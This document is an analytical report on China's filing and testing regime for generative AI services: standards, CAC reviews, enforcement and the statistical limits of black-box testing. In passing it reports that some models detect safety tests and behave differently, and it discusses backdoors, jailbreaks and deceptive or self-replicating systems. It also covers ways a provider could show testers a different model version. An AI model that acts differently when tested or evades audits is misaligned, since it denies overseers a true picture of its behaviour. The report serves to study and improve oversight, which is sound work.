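The new document keeps most of the figures for keywords, questions and answers in TC260-003, which AGORA has archived in translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260-003 required three separate tests of 1,000 questions, using human judges, keywords and classifiers. In one small change, the new document combines the keyword and classifier tests into a single software check. It also requires the question banks to cover every language and type of content that the service offers.

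The legal weight of the figures has changed more. TC260-003 put the pass marks in its main text as things a provider "shall" achieve. The national standard keeps only two of them in its main text, the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for the model's answers. The list of risks and nearly all the figures are in appendices that the contents page marks as "informative" (for reference). Since the whole standard is formally a recommendation, a company could argue that it may use other methods for the rest. That argument would probably not help much in practice, because the compliance guide, written after the standard took effect, still advises applicants to list at least 10,000 keywords, the figure in the appendix, and refers them to the standard for what the test questions should cover.

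The new standard no longer requires a company to assess the security of its chip supply, a clause that CSET had singled out as a notable addition to the 2024 document. It also drops the rule that anyone building on another firm's model must use a filed one, though the compliance guide still advises companies to choose filed models. Under TC260-003, companies were to act against users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending them. Each company can now set its own limits but must announce them. The additions include regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and rules for models that run on phones, including a requirement for a built-in module that reviews content and keeps logs.

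One sentence in the 2024 document also covered more extreme dangers. It told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about systems that might deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also mentioned the risk of people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The sentence was added after the October 2023 draft and does not appear among the general provisions in CSET's translation of that draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023).

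Bit Wise noticed that the May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped this sentence. The final text does not restore it, and its list of 31 risks does not mention deception, self-replication, malware or weapons. Some dangerous answers might still count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, but a company can meet every quota without asking its model about a pathogen or a computer virus. The deletion removed the only passage that told companies to think about such risks when preparing a filing, though it removed no test, because TC260-003 had never attached one to the sentence.

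### Demands above the written minimum

Applicants reportedly have to do more than the standard says. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the CAC required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives safe answers. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The first range is 10 to 35 times the standard's minimum for the general question bank, and the second is 10 to 20 times its minimum for questions to refuse. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes the Journal's passage.

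According to Bit Wise, the technology company NetEase recommended lower figures that were still above the minimum: 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. It did so because provincial offices often demanded higher scores than the draft standard required. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has an interest in making the process sound difficult. But the compliance guide also reports that some provinces want more than 10,000 keywords. According to the guide, applicants in Guangdong need 200 keywords for each political risk and each discrimination risk, which is twice what the standard requires for discrimination.

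The accounts disagree too much to establish a single unwritten standard. The Journal's sources may have had large developers with general chatbots in mind, while NetEase was advising companies of all sizes. Both accounts date from before the national standard took effect. They agree that a company that only just met the written minimums could expect trouble. The pass mark in practice may therefore depend on the province and the year, and a filing number does not show which demands a company had to meet.

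In December 2025, the Journal's *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reported that Beijing had formalised rules in November that it had been working on with AI companies. November is also when the national standard took effect. According to the article, the rules require companies to train chatbots on data filtered for politically sensitive content, and the chatbots must pass an ideological test before going public.

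A market has grown up for help with preparing filings. TC260-003 already allowed companies to hire an outside agency for the assessment, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that practically nobody did so at first. The compliance guide now suggests that companies consider hiring one, because poor paperwork is a common reason for delay. 数世咨询, a Chinese security consultancy, found in a 2025 survey of vendors that demand for products to protect large models had begun to grow rapidly that year, driven mainly by compliance. Because the survey covers sellers, it is better evidence of what they offer than of how many applicants buy it.

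Outside help can improve a filing, since a specialist may find gaps that a small company would miss. But if one agency gives many applicants similar questions and helps them adjust their models to those questions, high scores may mostly show that the agency knows what officials look for.

### Records and promises

Some claims in the security self-assessment leave evidence, but officials have to take others on trust. For most of its requirements, the standard specifies which documents an assessor should read, and officials can use the same methods as companies. But the usual attachments do not include the underlying licences, contracts and logs, so officials who want to see them would have to ask the company or visit it.

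| Company's claim | What an official could check | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| It obtained its training data lawfully | Licences, contracts, collection records, users' permissions | That it has declared all the data it used |
| It filtered the data | Screening records and a fresh sample | That the sample comes from the data used for training |
| Trained staff labelled the data and others reviewed it | Test results and task records | That staff followed the rules and did not fill in records afterwards |
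| The model gives acceptable answers | The test questions, which officials can put to the model again | That the reported results are typical of the model |
| The model has no backdoors | The detection plan and records of checks | That the checks could have found one |
| It tests the model again after important updates | A report for each such update | Which updates it considers important |

The claims about the model's answers are the easiest to check, since an official with a test account can repeat the questions. Any user can also confirm that the complaint channel works and that the option to keep their messages out of training is easy to find (the standard suggests no more than four clicks).

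Data licences are useful evidence about the data they cover, but they cannot show that a company left nothing out. A company that trained on pirated books would have no reason to list them. Bit Wise cites L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, who argued that companies may train on data that breaks the rules and hide it from regulators. To check for hidden data, officials would need access to the company's storage and training records, which neither filing procedure routinely provides.

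The compliance guide warns about false filings, including reports with little substance, statements about data sources that do not match the facts, and companies that hide their use of an unfiled foreign model. It gives no figures for how often this happens. The 2025 enforcement cases it lists all concern companies that skipped the assessment or filing altogether, which is much easier to detect than a false self-assessment.

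When a company assessed itself under TC260-003, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person responsible for its legal review all had to sign the report, so that someone would be answerable for its contents. The company also had to mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, with evidence or an explanation. It could report that it failed some requirements and describe how it planned to fix the problem. The national standard contains no rule on signatures, though the CAC's own forms may still require them.

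Officials also need the expertise to recognise a weak report. Sheehan and Du cite an account of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. That account dates from 2022 or earlier, before model filing began. In 2026, however, Pi and colleagues were still unsure whether the authorities could fully verify such detailed submissions.

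## What the authorities test before launch and follow afterwards

After a company submits its documents for model filing, officials test the model themselves by asking it questions, and the service normally cannot open to the public until they accept the results. The CAC does not appear to have published a full description of this review. Outsiders have pieced it together from a city government's guide, lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise between April and June 2024, company staff who spoke to the Financial Times that July, and short official notices since then.

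### From first contact to filing number

The clearest official outline is in the Guangzhou city guide. It has no date, but the file name of one of its screenshots contains a time stamp from January 2025, so the text probably dates from then or later. It sets out six steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial CAC office and receives the filing form.
2. It prepares its papers according to the form and a list of assessment points.
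3. It carries out its own assessment and sets up test accounts.
4. It gives the papers and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the papers and runs a security test on the model. If either falls short, the company corrects the papers or adjusts the model, following the office's feedback, and submits again. Otherwise the office sends the file to the central CAC.
6. The central CAC reviews the papers again and carries out a technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start the filing over.

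The guide lists the same steps for local registration, except that applicants don't need the security self-assessment. This may be loose drafting, since the CAC's notices leave registration to local offices. Or Guangdong may be testing some apps that only call a filed model, which would go beyond the record-keeping that Pi and colleagues describe.

For the test, the company gives officials details of its programming interface and two kinds of test account, one with its additional moderation rules switched on and one without them. The moderated account shows officials roughly what the public will see. The unmoderated account brings them closer to the model's own answers, to which the national standard's 90% pass mark also applies. By comparing the two, officials could tell whether acceptable answers come from the model itself or from the company's filters. The lawyers interviewed in 2024 mentioned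 test accounts but not this distinction, so it may be newer than the interviews or specific to Guangdong.

The best account of the questioning is the Financial Times report of 17 July 2024, which the linguistics blog Language Log quotes at length in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. People involved in the process told the newspaper that officials put batches of questions to each model, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI all had to take part. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise that spring also agreed that the tests centred on content security. A year earlier, Zhong Lun's guide, republished by Mondaq, had listed the main issues in the new assessment as ideological security, legal and ethical security, and technical security.

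Staff at firms that help companies through the process told the Financial Times that the CAC also limited how many questions a model could decline during the tests. The newspaper put the limit at 5% of all questions, but the written standard applies it only to questions that a model should answer, so a model can pass while avoiding the most sensitive subjects. At the time of the newspaper's report, Baidu's chatbot told users who asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 4 June 1989 or about jokes mocking Xi to try a different question. Alibaba's replied that it had not yet learned how to answer.

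### Repeated rounds

An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou described the review to the Financial Times. A special CAC team carried out the audit in a conference room at the company's office. The company failed the first time, and the reason "wasn't very clear", so its staff asked people at other companies what might have gone wrong. They adjusted the model partly by guesswork and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

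This is one anonymous account, but it fits the repeated adjustments that lawyers described to Bit Wise. It fits less well with the Guangzhou guide, which tells companies to make changes based on the office's feedback. Feedback may have improved after 2024, or the guide may describe how the process is supposed to work. A company that doesn't know which answers failed has a strong incentive to block more than officials want, which could explain why the CAC needed a limit on refusals.

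The guide also says that officials review Guangdong models at both the provincial and the central level, which settles the lawyers' disagreement for that province, at least on paper. Beijing seems to work in a similar way. The Beijing Municipal Government's notice *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (November 2025) reported that the city had recommended Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant for filing, and that the assistant had then passed review by "multiple national authorities", including the central cyberspace office.

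Two details of the Mercedes-Benz case do not fit the usual description. Bit Wise concluded in 2024 that the CAC was the only agency responsible for enforcement, yet the Beijing notice mentions several national authorities, without naming the others. The assistant also went through full filing, although one might have expected local registration because it uses Douyin's Skylark model. Mercedes-Benz may have changed the model enough that it was no longer directly calling another company's, but the notice does not explain why the assistant went through full filing.

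### What remains secret

No official source gives the questions the authorities ask or the score a model needs to pass. The standard's pass marks apply to the company's own tests. Officials could use the same marks, but NetEase's advice to aim higher suggests at least some provincial offices do not.

It is also unclear who runs the tests. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced them, but Bit Wise could not find out to which agencies. The telecoms ministry, MIIT, runs a separate security assessment for new internet services. Zhong Lun reported in a 2023 guide that MIIT had recognised institutions to carry out this assessment, and that its content largely overlapped with what the CAC was demanding from developers of large models. Those institutions would be natural candidates to run the CAC's tests, but there is no evidence in the sources that the CAC uses them.

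None of these accounts describes officials examining a model's weights, source code or training logs. Under the Guangzhou guide, companies provide only descriptions of the algorithm and training data, and black-box access to the service through a download link, the interface and test accounts. The team that visited the Hangzhou company could have asked to see more, but the employee's account mentions only an "audit". Officials may therefore carry out deeper inspections that nobody has described publicly.

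Nobody has published a comparison of the provinces. According to the lawyers, one company's experience might not apply to another, and the procedure could change within three months. Differences between provinces could matter a great deal, because a company deals mainly with its local office.

### Backlog and speed

It is not known how many officials work on model filing, so the only evidence of capacity is how long filings take and how many the CAC completes. In 2023 Zhong Lun described the new assessment's duration as "unknown" and its pass rate as "low", whereas most applicants had passed the 2018 assessment.

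The CAC had faced a backlog before the one that a lawyer described to Bit Wise in 2024. That spring the agency had relaxed its security assessments of data exports, partly because officials could not process them all. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and reduce its cost to companies.

At a press conference in February 2026, Beijing city officials said that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a brief news item. They said the guidance had helped 54 models through filing and 43 products through registration. Beijing then had 216 filed models, more than a quarter of the national total. The average may not cover the months a company spends preparing its papers, and it is weak evidence of how long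 filing takes in provinces with fewer applicants.

National output has also risen. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives those for January and February 2026. The CAC (国家网信办) notice of 20 November gives the figures for September and October, and those for the months between can be calculated from the CAC's running totals.

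| Period | New filings | Filings per month | New local registrations | Registrations per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 330 | 28 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 24 | 46 | 23 |
| March–June 2026 | 192 | 48 | 117 | 29 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 62 | 133 | 67 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 67 | 224 | 112 |

The CAC completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025. The slow start to the year may partly reflect the Lunar New Year holiday. Filings later increased, possibly because the CAC hired more reviewers, companies submitted better paperwork, or officials spent less time on each model. The totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They also don't show whether the backlog has shrunk, because the CAC does not publish how many applications it receives.

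### Registration or licence

Bit Wise compared two nearly opposite descriptions of this system by scholars of Chinese AI policy. Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), cites lawyers' observations that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

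The word *beian* ("filing") supports Zhang's view, as does Article 17, which borrows its filing procedure from a rule that lets companies file up to ten working days after launch. Chinese law also treats filing and licensing differently. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, ministry rules such as the Interim Measures cannot create a licence, and an agency that refuses a licence must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. The Hangzhou company seems to have received neither.

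Some Chinese authorities have recognised the danger that officials may use filing as a licence. Guangzhou's rules on administrative filing, *广州市行政备案管理办法*, date from 2010 and were last amended in 2020. They define filing as sending documents to an agency to keep for reference, and they forbid agencies from using it as disguised licensing. These are city rules that give way to higher law, so they do not restrain the CAC. Yet the same city publishes a guide in which an AI company must pass two official reviews to get its filing number.

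The evidence from practice mostly supports Sheehan. Officials test models before launch, demand changes and make companies wait, as both the lawyers and the Hangzhou employee described. Official statements also describe models as approved. TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024) reported Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, as saying that more than 180 models had received approval to serve the public. The Beijing notice called the Mercedes-Benz assistant "approved for operation". Both texts are in English, so "approved" may be a translator's choice. But Pi and colleagues, working from the Chinese documents, also classify the system as pre-market approval and write that deploying a service without a filing number is illegal.

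The CAC does not publish refusals. According to Bit Wise, one lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because if it does not pass, it adjusts its model and tries again. Under the Guangzhou guide, a company can fail at the central stage, but it can then start over. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 large models in the country, of which about 45% had completed filing. This is not a pass rate, because 60 of the models came from academic research institutions, some of which may never have planned a public service, and other developers may not have applied yet.

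The lack of published refusals therefore does little to settle whether filing is a registration or a licence. There would be none to publish if the authorities accepted everyone, or if they kept weak applicants waiting until they improved or gave up. The delays and the forced changes to models are better evidence, and they suggest that filing works as a licence for companies with their own public model.

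Zhang's description fits companies that take the lighter routes. The CAC's two totals added up to 2,200 services at the end of October 2026, and 43% of these had only gone through local registration. Thousands of other entries in the algorithm registry belong to firms that filled in an online form. Much of the disagreement arises because the scholars have different procedures in mind, though Zhang's "many firms" would be misleading about the large developers whose chatbots most people use.

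### When a filed service changes

Bit Wise's sources said the CAC stays in contact with AI companies after launch, much as it does with older online platforms. The formal duties are narrower. A provider must report changes to its filed information within ten working days, according to Pi and colleagues. A provider that closes a recommendation service must cancel its filing within twenty working days.

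It is unclear when a new model version must be reported. A developer may replace the model behind a chatbot while the company, product name and purpose stay the same. The filed papers describe the model and its training data, so a strict reading would require the developer to update them. The national standard leaves each company to decide which updates are important enough for a new assessment. None of the published accounts describes officials routinely repeating their own tests when a new version comes out.

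In its notice for September and October 2026, the CAC (国家网信办) reported that one generative AI service had changed its filed information. At the beginning of September, 1,112 services were on file. Chinese developers release new models every few months, so it is very unlikely that only one of these services received a significant update in those two months.

The figure shows that the CAC has a procedure for changes and that someone used it, but not how often companies updated their models or how many failed to report an update. Companies may treat a new version as covered by the existing filing, or submit it as a new service, which would put it among the 133 new filings. They may also report some changes that the CAC leaves out of its notices. The notice does not identify the service, specify whether the change involved the model, the company's details or the product's functions, or record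 whether anyone tested the service again.

Apple may be the company concerned. A headline dated 9 November, listed beside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), reports that Apple Intelligence had also completed filing for Apple's tablets and laptops. The timing is close, but the headline does not connect Apple's filing with the one in the notice. It does suggest that extending a filed phone service to other kinds of device requires a further step with the regulator. Outsiders can easily see that kind of change, but they may not so easily see a change to the model's weights.

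The requirement to display the model's name and filing number lets users check that a filing exists, but local lists can be less helpful. When Shanghai added 11 services on 3 August 2026, for a total of 211, the announcement did not give their names or functions, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). Even with a complete entry, a user could not tell whether the model now answering is the one officials tested.

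### App stores, takedowns and penalties

App stores do part of the enforcement. The removals of July 2023, which 解 and 赵 described, were an early case. Pi and colleagues report that some stores have since begun to require an algorithm filing number before they list a new app. By July 2026 Huawei had added a special check of generative AI filings and content labels to its store. These checks take the regulator little effort, but they cover only products that reach users through a store, not websites or models that people download and run themselves.

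In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses in AI applications, and failure to file or register was the first problem on its list. The campaign also targeted weak moderation, missing labels on AI-generated content, and data poisoning, in which someone plants material to corrupt a model's training or answers. The CAC's statement of 6 July 2026, carried by Xinhua, gives the results of the first phase:

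- action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products
- removal of over 6 million pieces of illegal content
- action against more than 26,000 accounts
- removal of over 1,300 AI-related goods from sale and of nine open-source data sets.

The 14,000 products are nearly nine times the 1,586 services that had completed filing or registration by the end of June, which suggests that a large part of the Chinese AI market had not gone through either procedure. The comparison is rough because the CAC did not break the total down by offence, and some of the products may have been filed and lacked only labels. The Chinese word for the action taken, *chuzhi* (处置), can also mean anything from a demand for corrections to a takedown.

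The same statement briefly describes how local offices supervise services once they are online. Beijing combined checks by the platforms themselves with regular patrols, technical screening and tips. Guangdong used automated sweeps, human review, site visits and formal talks with companies, while Jiangsu opened a channel for public complaints. In Zhejiang, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, officials looked at companies' moderation and the security of their training data. They also had companies improve how their systems judge the meaning of a text and run frequent regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether an update has made anything worse. This is the closest any of these sources comes to describing official supervision of model updates, though the companies run the tests themselves. The statement does not explain how officials examined the training data.

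Other published cases mostly concern labels. Pi and colleagues cite a People's Daily report of 26 November 2025 on action against apps that had broken the labelling rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the CAC had local authorities issue warnings and correction orders over labelling to the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. Officials can spot these offences from outside the company, as they can the skipped filings in the compliance guide's 2025 cases. None of the cases involves a company that filed a false self-assessment or replaced the model behind a filed service without reporting it.

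The possible penalties are heavier than the ones in these reports. Pi and colleagues list blocked launches, forced takedowns, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. According to Mills, the amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan from January 2026. A fine of that size would hurt a small developer but hardly a company like ByteDance. Losing access to Chinese users would be a far greater threat to a company that large.

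The CAC announced the campaign's second phase on 2 September 2026, targeting false information, violent and vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. Failure to file was no longer among the listed priorities.

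## What this kind of testing can and cannot establish

The CAC's review can show that a service gave acceptable answers to most of the questions officials asked it before launch. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, the model without its filters, and the version users reach six months later. Officials could learn more about rare failures by asking more questions, but they would need a different kind of access to assess the unfiltered model and later versions.

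### Three levels of access

The simplest tests use black-box access, meaning the tester can only send prompts and read the answers. A tester can measure how often a service breaks the rules on a given set of questions, how often it refuses harmless ones, and whether well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, get past its safeguards. The answers don't reveal why the model produced them, or what it would do with a prompt nobody has tried. A backdoor, for example, stays hidden unless the tester happens to type its trigger. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks.

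Testers who have the weights can also study the model's internal activity while it computes an answer. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, this "white-box" access lets investigators compare the weights of two versions or inspect a model for backdoors, though the size of models and the state of the tools limit both. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which the company keeps the model and evaluators run any process they like on it without copying its parameters. Other arrangements give less than white-box access but let testers retrain a model on their own data, which can remove its refusals and so reveal what it can do without them.

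Other evidence lies outside the model, in training data, code, server logs and computing records. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" for access to a company's development and deployment information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to see how a company trains its models and allocates its computing power, and to interview its staff. Such records can show which data went into a model, which version ran on a given day, and whether the company did any training it did not mention. Someone with only the weights would not know most of this.

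As far as the 2024 interviews and the Guangzhou city guide show, Chinese officials rely on black-box tests and the company's own documents. *AI Forensics* treats an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who can go deeper only if the company cooperates. The CAC is better placed than most to get that cooperation because it can hold up a launch. Chinese officials also get access before launch, whereas Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products.

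### What 1,000 questions can show

The main test in the national standard lets a model pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. The company draws the questions at random, so a model that gives bad answers about 10% of the time could pass or fail by chance. The table gives the chance of passing one such test, assuming an unlimited supply of questions.

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing |
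|---|---|
| 91% | 88% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 88% | 3% |
| 87% | 0.2% |

This is quite a good check on ordinary performance. A model whose true rate is 85% has almost no chance of passing, and one at 95% has almost no chance of failing. The standard also requires a second test judged by software, which should make it even harder for a weak model to pass. But the test method in CSET's translation doesn't limit how often a company may draw a new sample. A model at 88% would have an even chance of passing at least once in about 25 independent draws.

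Rare failures are much harder to detect. Suppose a service answers 1,000 random prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate this limit, dividing three by the number of trials when none of them failed. A service that gives ten million answers a day could pass this test without a failure and still produce up to 30,000 bad answers daily.

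A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a million answers, but a service that gives about ten million answers a day would produce about ten such failures daily. A tester would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. This is an old result in reliability engineering. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, cites 1993 work on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small probability of failure.

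Public safety tests outside China have the same weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight sets of test prompts. If a model's true rate of harmful answers were one in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts would have a 73% chance of missing the problem. Reducing that chance below 5% would take at least 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets had 2,100. For a rate of one in 100, however, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets had at least that many.

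The larger question banks that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 would help but not solve the problem. If a model answered 70,000 random prompts without a failure, that would put its failure rate below about one in 23,000. At ten million answers a day, it could still fail up to about 430 times.

Models also generate text partly at random, so the same question can get an acceptable answer one time and a bad one the next. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) tested models by repeating the same prompts. Even at the lowest randomness setting, about 5.5% of the answers failed on average, and the rate rose with the setting. One answer to each of 1,000 questions can still give a fair estimate of the average failure rate. But it can't show that a model handles any particular question reliably, because a question that gets a bad answer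 one time in 20 will pass a single try 95% of the time. This makes the test less useful to a regulator with strong views on a few specific subjects.

### Questions written by the company

The rule of three applies only to the set of questions the tester samples from. If that set is a random selection of what users ask, the result also applies to users' questions in general. In the company's own test, the company writes the question bank, so the result applies only to that bank. A draw of 1,000 questions from a bank of exactly 2,000 measures the rate across the bank rather precisely, and a model with an 88% rate would pass only about 0.4% of the time. But the company can raise the rate by writing easier questions.

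The single pass mark makes this easier because a pooled score can hide a high failure rate on any one risk. A bank that just meets the minimums has 400 questions on "socialist core values". Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 180 of them and acceptable answers to the other 1,820 questions in the bank. Its overall rate is 91%, and it would pass about 95% of draws despite failing on 45% of the questions that matter most to the authorities. The separate refusal test would probably catch a model this bad, and officials surely would.

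The company also judges its own results. Its classifiers don't have to meet any accuracy standard, and if a classifier misses a third of the bad answers, a true failure rate of 15% is measured as 10%, which is a pass. Human judges offer some protection against this, but they work for the company too. A high score may also partly reflect practice on similar questions.

Answers to officials' own questions are better evidence, because the company neither wrote the questions nor knows them in advance. This secrecy frustrates applicants, but it makes the test harder to prepare for. Some of this advantage disappears over repeated rounds, as companies learn which answers cause trouble. Outsiders can't calculate even a simple bound from the official tests, because they don't know how many questions officials ask or how they choose them.

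Real users may argue with a chatbot after it refuses a question, and a test made up of single questions would miss what it says next. Bit Wise gives an invented example in which a model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen protests. The user then claims to be researching foreign misinformation and asks for examples, which the model supplies. Bit Wise adds that commercial Chinese models resist tricks this simple and that services usually close a chat after a refusal. A separate machine-learning security standard from March 2024 covers adversarial attacks and may apply in part.

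Some Chinese models, like at least one American model, behave differently when they detect a test, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. A larger sample does not correct for this, because every answer comes from the same test conditions.

### The model and the service around it

A chatbot is a model plus the software around it, such as keyword blocks, classifiers and hidden instructions, so a test through an ordinary account measures all of these together. A reader who commented on Bit Wise's article said that when they asked DeepSeek's chatbot about a highly sensitive subject, it began to answer, then deleted the whole answer and refused. This is one person's anecdote, but it is consistent with a service in which the model produces forbidden text and a separate filter removes it.

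App users are affected by the model's filtered answers, but its unfiltered behaviour matters to anyone who can bypass the filters, such as a business customer with a private installation. Guangdong's unmoderated test accounts give officials a partial view of that behaviour. However, officials rely on the company to have switched off moderation as it claims, and hidden instructions in the account may still steer the model.

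Testers can test the model and the filter separately and multiply their failure rates only if the filter is no worse on the prompts that cause the model to fail. In that case, if the model gives a bad answer 10% of the time and the filter misses one bad answer in 100, one answer in 1,000 should be bad and reach users. But slang, code words or a minority language could easily defeat both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a result on systems that fail only when every part fails. According to that result, testing the parts is no better than black-box testing of the whole unless testers know something about how the failures are related.

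The difference is greatest for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them without the company's filters. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist trick prompts. A good result for a company's chatbot is therefore almost no evidence about downloaded copies of the same model.

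### The version officials tested

No public record shows that the model answering users is the same one officials tested. The October 2023 draft of the technical requirements would have made companies re-file after important updates, but the national standard's clause on updates does not mention re-filing.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. China's closest equivalent is the duty to report changes to filed information.

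Companies can also replace a model without announcing an update. The best evidence comes from businesses that sell access to other developers' models and can save money by substituting cheaper ones. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 connections to such services and found seven whose answers did not match the promised model. An earlier audit, cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), found that a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. These findings show that a model's name is poor evidence of which model is running, but neither concerns filed Chinese chatbots, and some of the deviations may come from compressed copies rather than fraud.

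*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a provider sends only a small share of requests to a substitute and so leaves most answers unchanged. A company under CAC review would have a simpler option, because it knows which accounts belong to the testers and could give them a more cautious version than everyone else. There is no public evidence that a Chinese company has done this, but tests through known accounts could not rule it out.

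Officials could check for substitution in several ways. The method in *API-TAIL* requires the model's weights, because the auditor runs the advertised model and calculates how likely it would be to produce each text that the service returned. The auditor must also allow for legitimate differences in how companies set up the same model. *KBF* needs only prompts. It records how a reference model answers factual questions at the edge of its knowledge and later looks for the same pattern in the service's answers. In experiments, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and did not wrongly reject any genuine model.

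The CAC could use a method like this with the access it already has, by recording a fingerprint during the review and checking it later from ordinary accounts. The method would probably work best for detecting when a company has replaced one model with another. Light retraining could change a model's political answers while leaving most of its factual knowledge intact, and a fingerprint made from factual questions might miss the change.

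### Claims about training data

Even an honestly drawn sample of training data can miss many violations. The standard's check for personal information uses 4,000 random items. If none of them violates the requirement, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.075% of all items do. In a collection of a billion items, that could still be 750,000 violations. The estimate also doesn't cover any data the company hides from the assessor.

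Chatting with the finished model reveals only a little about its training data. A model that recites long passages from a particular book was probably trained on that book or on text that quotes it, but failure to recite the book doesn't show that it was left out. Access to the weights would allow further tests for traces of particular data, within the limits that *AI Forensics* notes.

Computing records offer a different way to check how much training data a company used, because the amount of computation in a training run depends largely on the size of the model and the quantity of data. If a company declared only half its data, its records would show more computing time than the declared data accounts for. The company might attribute the excess to failed runs and experiments, so the records would need to be detailed enough to check that explanation. According to published accounts, the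 filing papers cover the computing power used to run the service, which does not help reconstruct how the company trained the model.

### When repeated prompting is enough

Most of these limits may not matter very much for the content rules that dominate the filing system. The rules concern what users see, which a black-box test can check directly. The CAC can make a company fix a chatbot that mocked Xi Jinping without knowing why it did so. Users can also report bad answers, and a single bad answer rarely does damage that officials would consider irreversible.

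Frequent testing also makes up for small samples. Suppose officials ask a service 1,000 random questions a day from ordinary accounts. If the service fails 0.3% of the time, it has a 5% chance of getting through one day without a failure and practically no chance of lasting a week. The company can lose access to the Chinese market, so it has good reason to find failures before officials do. Alibaba argues in a white paper quoted by Bit Wise that content risk comes largely from users' malicious prompts, and services can suspend the users who send them.

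This defence of the Chinese approach is fairly strong on its own terms, but it depends on officials continuing to test after launch. The published accounts describe patrols and automated sweeps but don't give the number of questions involved. The defence also applies only to failures that somebody notices and can correct. A person who gets working malware from a chatbot has no reason to report it, and a single such answer may cause serious harm.

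### Evidence for stronger claims

Stronger claims would need additional evidence, and the kind depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one answer in 100,000 breaks the content rules | About 300,000 clean answers to a random sample of real users' prompts | Server logs and automated testing |
| The model behaves acceptably without filters | Tests of the model alone, including after attempts to retrain it | Weights, or supervised tests on the company's machines |
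| The best current methods find no backdoor | Inspection of the weights and internal activity | Weights, or supervised tests on the company's machines |
| The public uses the version that officials tested | A digital fingerprint of the tested weights, matched to reports from the computers that run the service | Deployment records and suitable hardware |
| The company declared all its training data | Data records that agree with training logs and computing use | Training and computing records, and staff interviews |

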